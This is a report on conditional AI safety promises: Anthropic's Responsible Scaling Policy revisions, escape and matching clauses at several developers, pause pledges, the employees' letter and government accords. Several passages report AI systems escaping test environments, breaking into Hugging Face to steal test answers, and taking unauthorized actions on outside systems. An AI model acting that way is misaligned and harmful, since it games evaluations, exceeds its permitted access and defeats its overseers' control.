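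It is harder to tell whether the condition has been met. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from biological weapons was low, though it couldn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. Its models passed most of the quick tests, but those tests don't prove that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. Proper laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in.

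A clause about competitors makes a commitment depend partly on what another company has built or how well that company guards it. Competitors can also affect an if-then commitment without such a clause, because a company may measure danger against a baseline that includes their products. Suppose a new chatbot gives detailed help with a weapon, and a rival's chatbot already gives the same help to anyone who asks. The new chatbot adds almost no danger compared with what is already available, but it adds a lot compared with a world that has only search engines and textbooks.

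The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) used search engines and textbooks as the baseline and explicitly excluded other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic wrote that the danger from other models did not justify danger from its own.

### From an emergency exception to an escape clause

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic also explicitly promised to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

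The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and if AI would help stop it. The company would consult governments first and publish its reasons as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with a risky product would not have met this description.

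METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had worked with Karnofsky on the idea of such policies and recommended a broader escape clause. The clause would let a company continue its work if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

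Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 included a broader clause of this kind in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and Anthropic did not have to try everything else first. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation.

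Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a situation. That may be true of every company at once. Suppose ten developers each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can correctly say that the other nine already account for 4.5 points and that its own half point makes little difference, yet together they create a risk of 5 percent a year. A small country can use the same argument to excuse its emissions.

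The footnote also let Anthropic act on a forecast, since the other developer only had to be on track to pass the threshold. If two companies had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards because it expected the other to do so, and both forecasts would come true.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the implied pause

Despite the footnote, many people took the promise to pause as binding. Anthropic had encouraged this by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the escape clause had made all the old commitments conditional in principle.

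On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and removed that description. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to promote the industry-wide recommendations but does not promise to follow them alone.

On security, for example, Anthropic promises unconditionally to maintain the ASL-3 safeguards it already had in place. Protection against theft by state-backed hackers, which the old policy seemed to require for more dangerous models, now appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

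Anthropic also took on two new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals against which it publicly grades itself, though it does not consider these goals hard commitments.

Anthropic has since made several smaller revisions. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as the current policy.

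### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence required | Promise | Delay included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon have one | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
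| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors that have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as Anthropic can tell | Yes, until Anthropic has caught up |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

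Both promises that include delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines very narrowly. Its models would have to be capable of replacing all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress would have to double for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if developers normally increase effective computing power ninefold in a year, they would have to increase it 81-fold.

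In July 2026, Anthropic added that a steady pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. A model that could help a terrorist make a virus but couldn't automate research would not trigger either promise to delay.

A company with a nine-month lead could spend six months on safety and still be first, so Anthropic can wait when it is far enough ahead. Anthropic's promise to wait is harder to trigger than to end, however. It applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and it lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant. The promise can apply even if competitors do nothing for safety, as long as they are far behind.

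Anthropic's promise for the scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures is closer to the EU's old offer of a 30 percent cut. It is a matching clause that applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from the promise. If every developer adopted the same clause, they could all remain careful, but they could also all remain careless, because none would have to move first. Reischmann's mechanism, in which each party chooses how many others must contribute, could make the clause less fragile. For example, Anthropic could promise to match its competitors once three of the largest had strong safeguards.

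The general upleveling promise applies to any model, however capable. If a competitor developed a filter that blocked twice as many requests for help with weapons and cost no more to run, Anthropic would try to match it but might go ahead with its next release in the meantime. A careful company would probably copy a cheap improvement anyway, so the promise may change little in any one case. Williams and Freund still value it and encourage other companies to make similar promises, because it rewards the first developer to improve by widening that developer's effect on the industry.

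None of these promises covers the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy, in which several developers are closely matched and some are careless. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might still pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover. According to the current wording, it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

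If Anthropic concludes that the industry is creating a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. The 2024 escape clause also required Anthropic to admit the risk and press for regulation, but not to obtain this approval.

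Anthropic will usually have more information than outsiders about which scenario applies, but it acknowledges that it will often not have enough to know and will have to use its best judgment.

### A lower starting point

Williams and Freund also identify a change in Anthropic's starting level of safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level and had, in effect, an escape clause that let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and has, in effect, a matching clause, under which it adopts stronger safeguards if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

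As with climate pledges, the difference in wording matters when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Anthropic suspects that a competitor's safeguards are weak but can't confirm it. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have kept its own strong safeguards unless it was willing to act on the suspicion. Under the new wording, it can stay at the lower level of safeguards because it has no strong evidence that the competitor is careful.

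Using the old escape clause would also have embarrassed Anthropic, because it would have had to weaken safeguards it had promised and admit that AI systems, including its own, were dangerous. Under the new policy, it can leave out the stronger safeguards without breaking a promise, but it must still report the remaining risk.

The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests. Anthropic interpreted both policies itself and could revise either, and it had never properly defined the safeguards beyond ASL-3. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. But the new starting point matters for future models, which are likely to be more dangerous.

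### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic had hoped that its tests would produce clear evidence of danger and that governments would respond with regulation. The evidence stayed ambiguous, and American politics turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. The stronger safeguards in the old policy also looked very hard for one company to achieve. RAND, an American research institute, had described its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible" and expected that meeting it would require help from national security agencies.

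Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy. It also argues that stopping development while others continue might make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development and careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

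Karnofsky, who speaks for himself and not the company, had pushed for the change since February 2025, partly because of how the old policy affected judgment inside Anthropic. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have to slow down or pause, potentially for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models were less capable than that, or that its safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. An if-then commitment can therefore distort the measurement it depends on when the company that does the measuring would also have to act on the result.

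He also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. A company may go through a long period when it can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He expects that if it paused then, its warning would look like a false alarm, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. A company still in the lead might have more success in proposing that everyone slow down, because nobody could accuse it of doing so to avoid losing.

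Anthropic's official account attributes the change to a collective action problem. Karnofsky, however, does not see the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, conditional promises can do little to influence those companies, just as they can do little to persuade a government that listens mainly to its coal industry.

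This helps explain why the promises in Appendix A are so limited. Karnofsky describes them as a way to signal intentions, and thinks solving a coordination problem would take a different mechanism. If a stricter rule required Anthropic to pause unless it had proof that its competitors were taking some precaution, the company could be committed to a pause that had serious downsides and that nobody considered wise.

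He still expects the promises to help if other developers approach safety similarly. If Anthropic found strong evidence that its models would not cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes, he expects it would publish the evidence or offer to show it to competitors privately. A competitor with a similar clause would then have to try to match that evidence.

### The case against version 3.0

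Much of the criticism concerns trust. The reader who doubted the filters also recalled hearing from Anthropic employees, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. The reader also said employees had dismissed warnings that Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed hackers and would end up changing the requirement. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise. But he points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

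Williams and Freund initially disliked the change, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and possibly action from regulators. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic admits the danger in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway. A real pause might also have convinced others that the risks were serious.

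Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will imitate Anthropic. Eleven others had published similar frameworks since 2023, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Those companies could now weaken their own promises and point to Anthropic, without adopting the reports and roadmap that it introduced to compensate. Williams and Freund also argue that if collective action really is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. They add that it could easily have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

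Karnofsky replies that the old promise was worth little. He doesn't believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, so he sees little harm in admitting it. Changing the policy at the last moment, with a dangerous model ready for release, would have sent a worse signal to competitors. Regulators might conclude from the change that companies aren't committed to what they recommend, or that safety can't be left to the companies. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true.

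Williams and Freund became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its influence on safety. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but this would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. The third option was to drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. Williams and Freund prefer this option because they think it is better for the company to be honest about a constraint than to have a promise it won't keep.

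The argument for honesty is convincing, but the new policy doesn't remove the incentive that made the escape clause worrying. Anthropic can still justify a risky release partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little to the danger, so it has a reason to understate what they add. The reporting and approval rules may restrain it. Even so, Anthropic has moved a long way from its position in 2023, when it refused to treat the danger from other companies' models as an excuse.

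The first results of the new approach are encouraging but limited. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of getting better at finding ways around its own filters against chemical and biological weapons. It aimed to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and it judged the result itself.

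### Clauses at other companies

OpenAI attached more conditions to its escape clause than Anthropic did in 2024. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

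The last requirement limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and a competitor released a dangerous model with a score of 40 while OpenAI's score was 80. OpenAI could go down to 41 but no further. If the competitor had made the same promise, it could not respond by going lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. But the limit depends on the least careful developer. If a third company without such a promise released a model with a score of 10, OpenAI could go down to 11, provided it met the other conditions.

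In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise goes further than any of Anthropic's because it commits OpenAI to stop competing. But OpenAI would first have to decide that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, and its investors would have a great deal to lose if it did.

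In February 2025, Google DeepMind took a position similar to the one Anthropic later adopted. In its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they would do much less good if only some developers used them. It also warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic was therefore not the first large developer to openly make its safeguards conditional on what competitors do, although it abandoned a more explicit promise in doing so.

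Meta and Microsoft took competitors into account mainly through the baseline they used to judge a model's risk. Meta's February 2025 framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released a model that made the same catastrophe possible, Meta could presumably argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, also compared a model with the tools and information already available, including models that anyone can download. Such a baseline can have much the same effect as an escape clause, but the company doesn't have to announce that it is using one.

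xAI's August 2025 framework set some limits as fixed test scores. For example, its models had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test. This limit is undemanding, but it doesn't loosen when a competitor becomes less careful.

| Company and date of wording | If competitors are less careful | If competitors are more careful or ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No promise to pause, but it would "strongly consider" doing so | Matches strong safeguards on highly capable models if all relevant competitors have them, and tries to match better safeguards of similar cost |
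| OpenAI, 2018 and April 2025 | May relax its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the competitor | Stops competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and assists it |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May not adopt some safeguards | May adopt them if others do, without a definite promise |
| Meta, February 2025 | No explicit clause apparent, but existing dangers affect the baseline | None apparent |
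| Microsoft, February 2025 | No explicit clause apparent, but existing tools affect the baseline | None apparent |
| xAI, August 2025 | None apparent | None apparent |

The companies mostly reserve the right to do less, or to withhold a safeguard, when others are careless. Definite promises to do more are rarer and apply in narrower circumstances. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, conditional pledges tend to be promises to do more.

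### Has any company used its clause?

No developer appears to have formally invoked a clause about competitors. Anthropic never announced that it was using its 2023 exception or its 2024 escape clause, and it writes in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it was relaxing its safeguards, and it does not seem to have done so.

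Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed the escape clause, but Karnofsky considered this and decided against it. He thought hardly anyone would respond if Anthropic invoked the clause, though some people expected that doing so would alarm the public and lead to action. He also thought other developers would learn that they could abandon a safety promise once it became inconvenient. Anthropic rewrote its promise before it had to decide whether its competitors had met the condition for relaxing it, whereas the EU kept its conditional climate offer and declared that other countries had not met the terms.

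Matching clauses are harder to observe in use. If Anthropic copies a competitor's filter to keep its promise on general upleveling, outsiders may see only a product improvement. A delay under the other two scenarios would be more visible, but a company can also delay a model for unrelated reasons. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports one such delay, in late 2026.

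Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also stated a condition for stopping that does not depend on competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

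## Joint slowdowns and government accords on AI

A clause about competitors in a company's safety policy is a promise that the company can change on its own. Campaigners, employees, executives and governments have also tried to get several developers to slow down or add safeguards together. Few of their statements contain a reciprocal condition, and those that do leave it unclear who would have to stop and when.

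### Would executives pause if everyone else did?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be verifiable and include all key developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. No leading developer paused. The letter didn't ask any company to say what it would do if the others agreed.

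Later campaigners asked AI companies for conditional pledges of this kind. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, to say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did too. In March 2026, protesters made a similar demand at developers' offices in San Francisco. Like the pledge "I cut if all ten cut", such a promise doesn't require a company to act until all the others have agreed, so campaigners could hope to collect the promises one at a time.

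Hassabis came close to making a conditional pledge at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulators and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," and added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they approached AGI.

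This is a clear reciprocal condition, but the promise is weak. Chang asked what Hassabis would advocate, not what his company would do, and the company's owner, Google, promised nothing. The condition also required every other big company to be willing, so a single refusal would have released him. Nobody specified how long the pause would last or who would check it.

On a panel at the same meeting, Dario Amodei made cooperation conditional on the United States ending sales of advanced chips to China. The race would then be between him and Hassabis, he said, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out.

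Antitrust law gives executives a reason to stay vague. Competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel restricting supply, and even a public offer to do so can be risky. In 2006, American regulators acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had suggested on a call with investors that a rival join it in ending a price war. A pause for safety has a better justification, but a company's lawyers would probably still want the government's approval first.

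### The employees' letter

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. About a week later, on 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the statement with 1,224 signatures.

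The employees wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and that the world lacked the tools to slow it deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not promise to slow down or ask any company to do so yet.

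Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early count found 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10 percent of its employees), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 from Google (about 2 percent). Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, though OpenAI wrote only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

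The letter was popular partly because its demands were so modest. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, called the statement decent but said it played down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that the careful wording let people sign even if they disagreed about how great the danger was or whether to slow down now. Governments at the Paris climate talks had used vague wording in much the same way.

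The letter still identified a real obstacle to a reciprocal pledge. A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do must be able to tell whether they have. Training happens inside private data centres, so a competitor could announce a pause and continue in secret. Experts told Nolan that developers want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to every company at the same time and let somebody verify the slowdown.

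Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had temporarily stopped some training and some cybersecurity tests, after OpenAI had disclosed its own pause. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry thought the letter had directly caused both pauses. But each company's models had recently broken into systems they weren't supposed to access, so each had a reason to pause regardless of the letter or what its rival did.

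### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic promised alone

Amodei (September 2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He was also worried by the Hugging Face break-in, and thought that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

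Amodei saw little point in the pause campaigners proposed in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from existing models and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

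His plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step alone, by opening itself to inspection, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. The second step needed the rest of the industry to take part, and it needed government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Amodei therefore didn't treat a significant slowdown as something Anthropic could take on alone. He didn't say exactly what Anthropic would do if, for example, two of its three main rivals agreed to a limit.

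In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined American legislation to carry out the plan. He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future ones. He also proposed blocking companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The thresholds work like if-then commitments, except that a government would enforce them on everyone.

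Anthropic adopted a shorter version of the waiting period on its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the next. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the time Amodei wants the law to require. This resembles a conditional pledge with a small baseline and a larger extra part, except that the extra part depends on legislation, not on competitors' promises.

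### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off work on its next model, but news reports differed on what it had delayed. Eadicicco (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that it was delaying training.

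The essay's account of the delay supports Ortutay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant paragraph in full. In it, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The later start will presumably delay the model's release too, but Amodei doesn't announce in this paragraph a hold on models Anthropic has already trained.

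Anthropic wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The step was unilateral and unconditional, since Anthropic had already decided when he announced it and he attached no condition about competitors.

He called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a company's three-month lead.

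In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the delay will do much less for safety than this suggests. The model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its other research, so it can develop better methods in the meantime and apply them when pretraining starts. A company that delays can therefore lose part of its commercial lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

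Lifland's group expects more from the waiting period. It estimates that Anthropic's 14-day period, if applied throughout the coming acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

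A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the delay was real, which is a problem for any rival that might want to match it.

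### Did other companies follow?

Amodei calls his theory of how unilateral steps spread the "Race to the Top". In his second essay, he describes one way it works. When a new recruit says they joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. A competitor that copies a practice for this reason is protecting its own interests, so Anthropic doesn't need to threaten to abandon the practice.

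The theory is most plausible for practices that help a company recruit much more than they hurt it in other ways. It is less plausible for slowing down, because a company that keeps going while its rival waits can gain customers and a technical lead. It might lose some recruits who care about safety, but it could attract others who want to work on the most advanced models.

AI companies have accepted outside inspection more widely than slowing down. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that after Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed independent auditors and shared standards. By the end of September, six companies had promised the White House that they would use external auditors or evaluators. Amodei wrote that the agreement called for steps similar to his own. But an auditor who checks a company's controls may see much less than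 an evaluator with an employee's access. The Hugging Face incident had also put every company under pressure to accept more scrutiny.

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay, possibly in response. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

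OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. A common score would make it easier to tell whether every developer was keeping to the same limit. But two models with equal scores could differ greatly in how dangerous they are, for example in how well they break into computers.

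Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Their commitment doesn't depend on what rivals do. But OpenAI presents the limits as rules for everyone, arguing that careful companies would otherwise fall behind, and doesn't promise to observe a limit alone. The essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

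OpenAI did not announce a new delay to match Anthropic's. It pointed out that it had already paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent got out of a training environment and onto the internet. That pause can't count as a response to Anthropic's, because it followed OpenAI's own incident and came two months before Amodei's announcement. No other frontier developer appears to have matched Anthropic's delay by early December, though they had only had a few days to do so.

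### The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord

Governments have also secured pledges from companies. On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also pledged to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

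That last promise is an if-then commitment with no exception for careless competitors, so its wording is stricter than most of what the companies have written since. But each company chose its own thresholds, the commitments were voluntary, and some signatories missed the Paris deadline. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published clauses about competitors that in effect added reciprocal conditions to the promise.

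The United States obtained a new set of promises on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.)

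Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
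- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal duties. It leaves open the possibility that laws will eventually codify the measures, but the companies accepted them regardless. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

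The accord contains no reciprocal condition. A company may not drop its auditor because a rival has done so, and no company promises to do more if the others do. Because the companies signed together, none had to be the first to accept the burden of outside audits. But none of the four layers requires a company to slow down, and one with excellent controls could accelerate while still complying. In that respect the accord is less demanding than the Seoul commitments, which could require a company to stop.

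### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for a joint slowdown, have agreed on much less. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, the two leaders affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As with the climate targets the two countries announced in 2014, neither leader's statement formally depended on the other's, but they made them at the same time. The promise also required little of either government, since neither seems to have wanted to let AI make that decision.

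In September 2026, during a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his second essay. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese networks, for instance, American officials could use the hotline to explain that it was an accident. It could also help each side learn how often the other loses control of its models. But by itself, the hotline does not commit either country to slow down or add safeguards if the other does.

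The main promises and proposals compare as follows:

| Statement | Date | What it promises | Reciprocal condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Stop if a company can't keep risk below its own threshold | No |
| Hassabis at Davos | January 2026 | Would probably advocate a pause | Yes, all other big companies must be willing |
| Employees' letter | July 2026 | Nothing, but asks for tools to slow down | No |
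| Amodei's first essay | September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | No for the evaluators, but wider limits need other companies and governments |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits | No |
| US–China hotline | September 2026 | A channel for reporting incidents | None apparent |
| Anthropic's delay and waiting period | November 2026 | At least six weeks before pretraining, and 14 days after training | No |
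| OpenAI's capability limits | November 2026 | Nothing definite yet | Not in so many words, but all developers would have to agree |

The firm promises are thus mostly unconditional and modest. The larger ones depend on others and remain vague.

### Treaties with a trigger

Some researchers would write a conditional halt to AI training into a treaty. In November 2024, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine. Its members would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would help determine when AI had reached that point. The proposal calls for at least the United States and China to join.

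The proposal combines two conditions. One concerns who joins, so that neither the United States nor China has to restrain its companies unless the other does too. The other is that AI becomes dangerous enough, so a government that doubts this will ever happen can sign and expect never to have to restrain its companies. That should make signing easier, much as the Paris Agreement was easy to ratify.

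The drawback of a slowdown triggered by a threshold is that a government must make the whole sacrifice at once, when it may have the most to gain from continuing. The country closest to the threshold would have reason to deny reaching it. Anthropic struggled to prove whether its own models had crossed a threshold, even with full access to them, and two rival governments would probably find it harder to agree on whether a model had.

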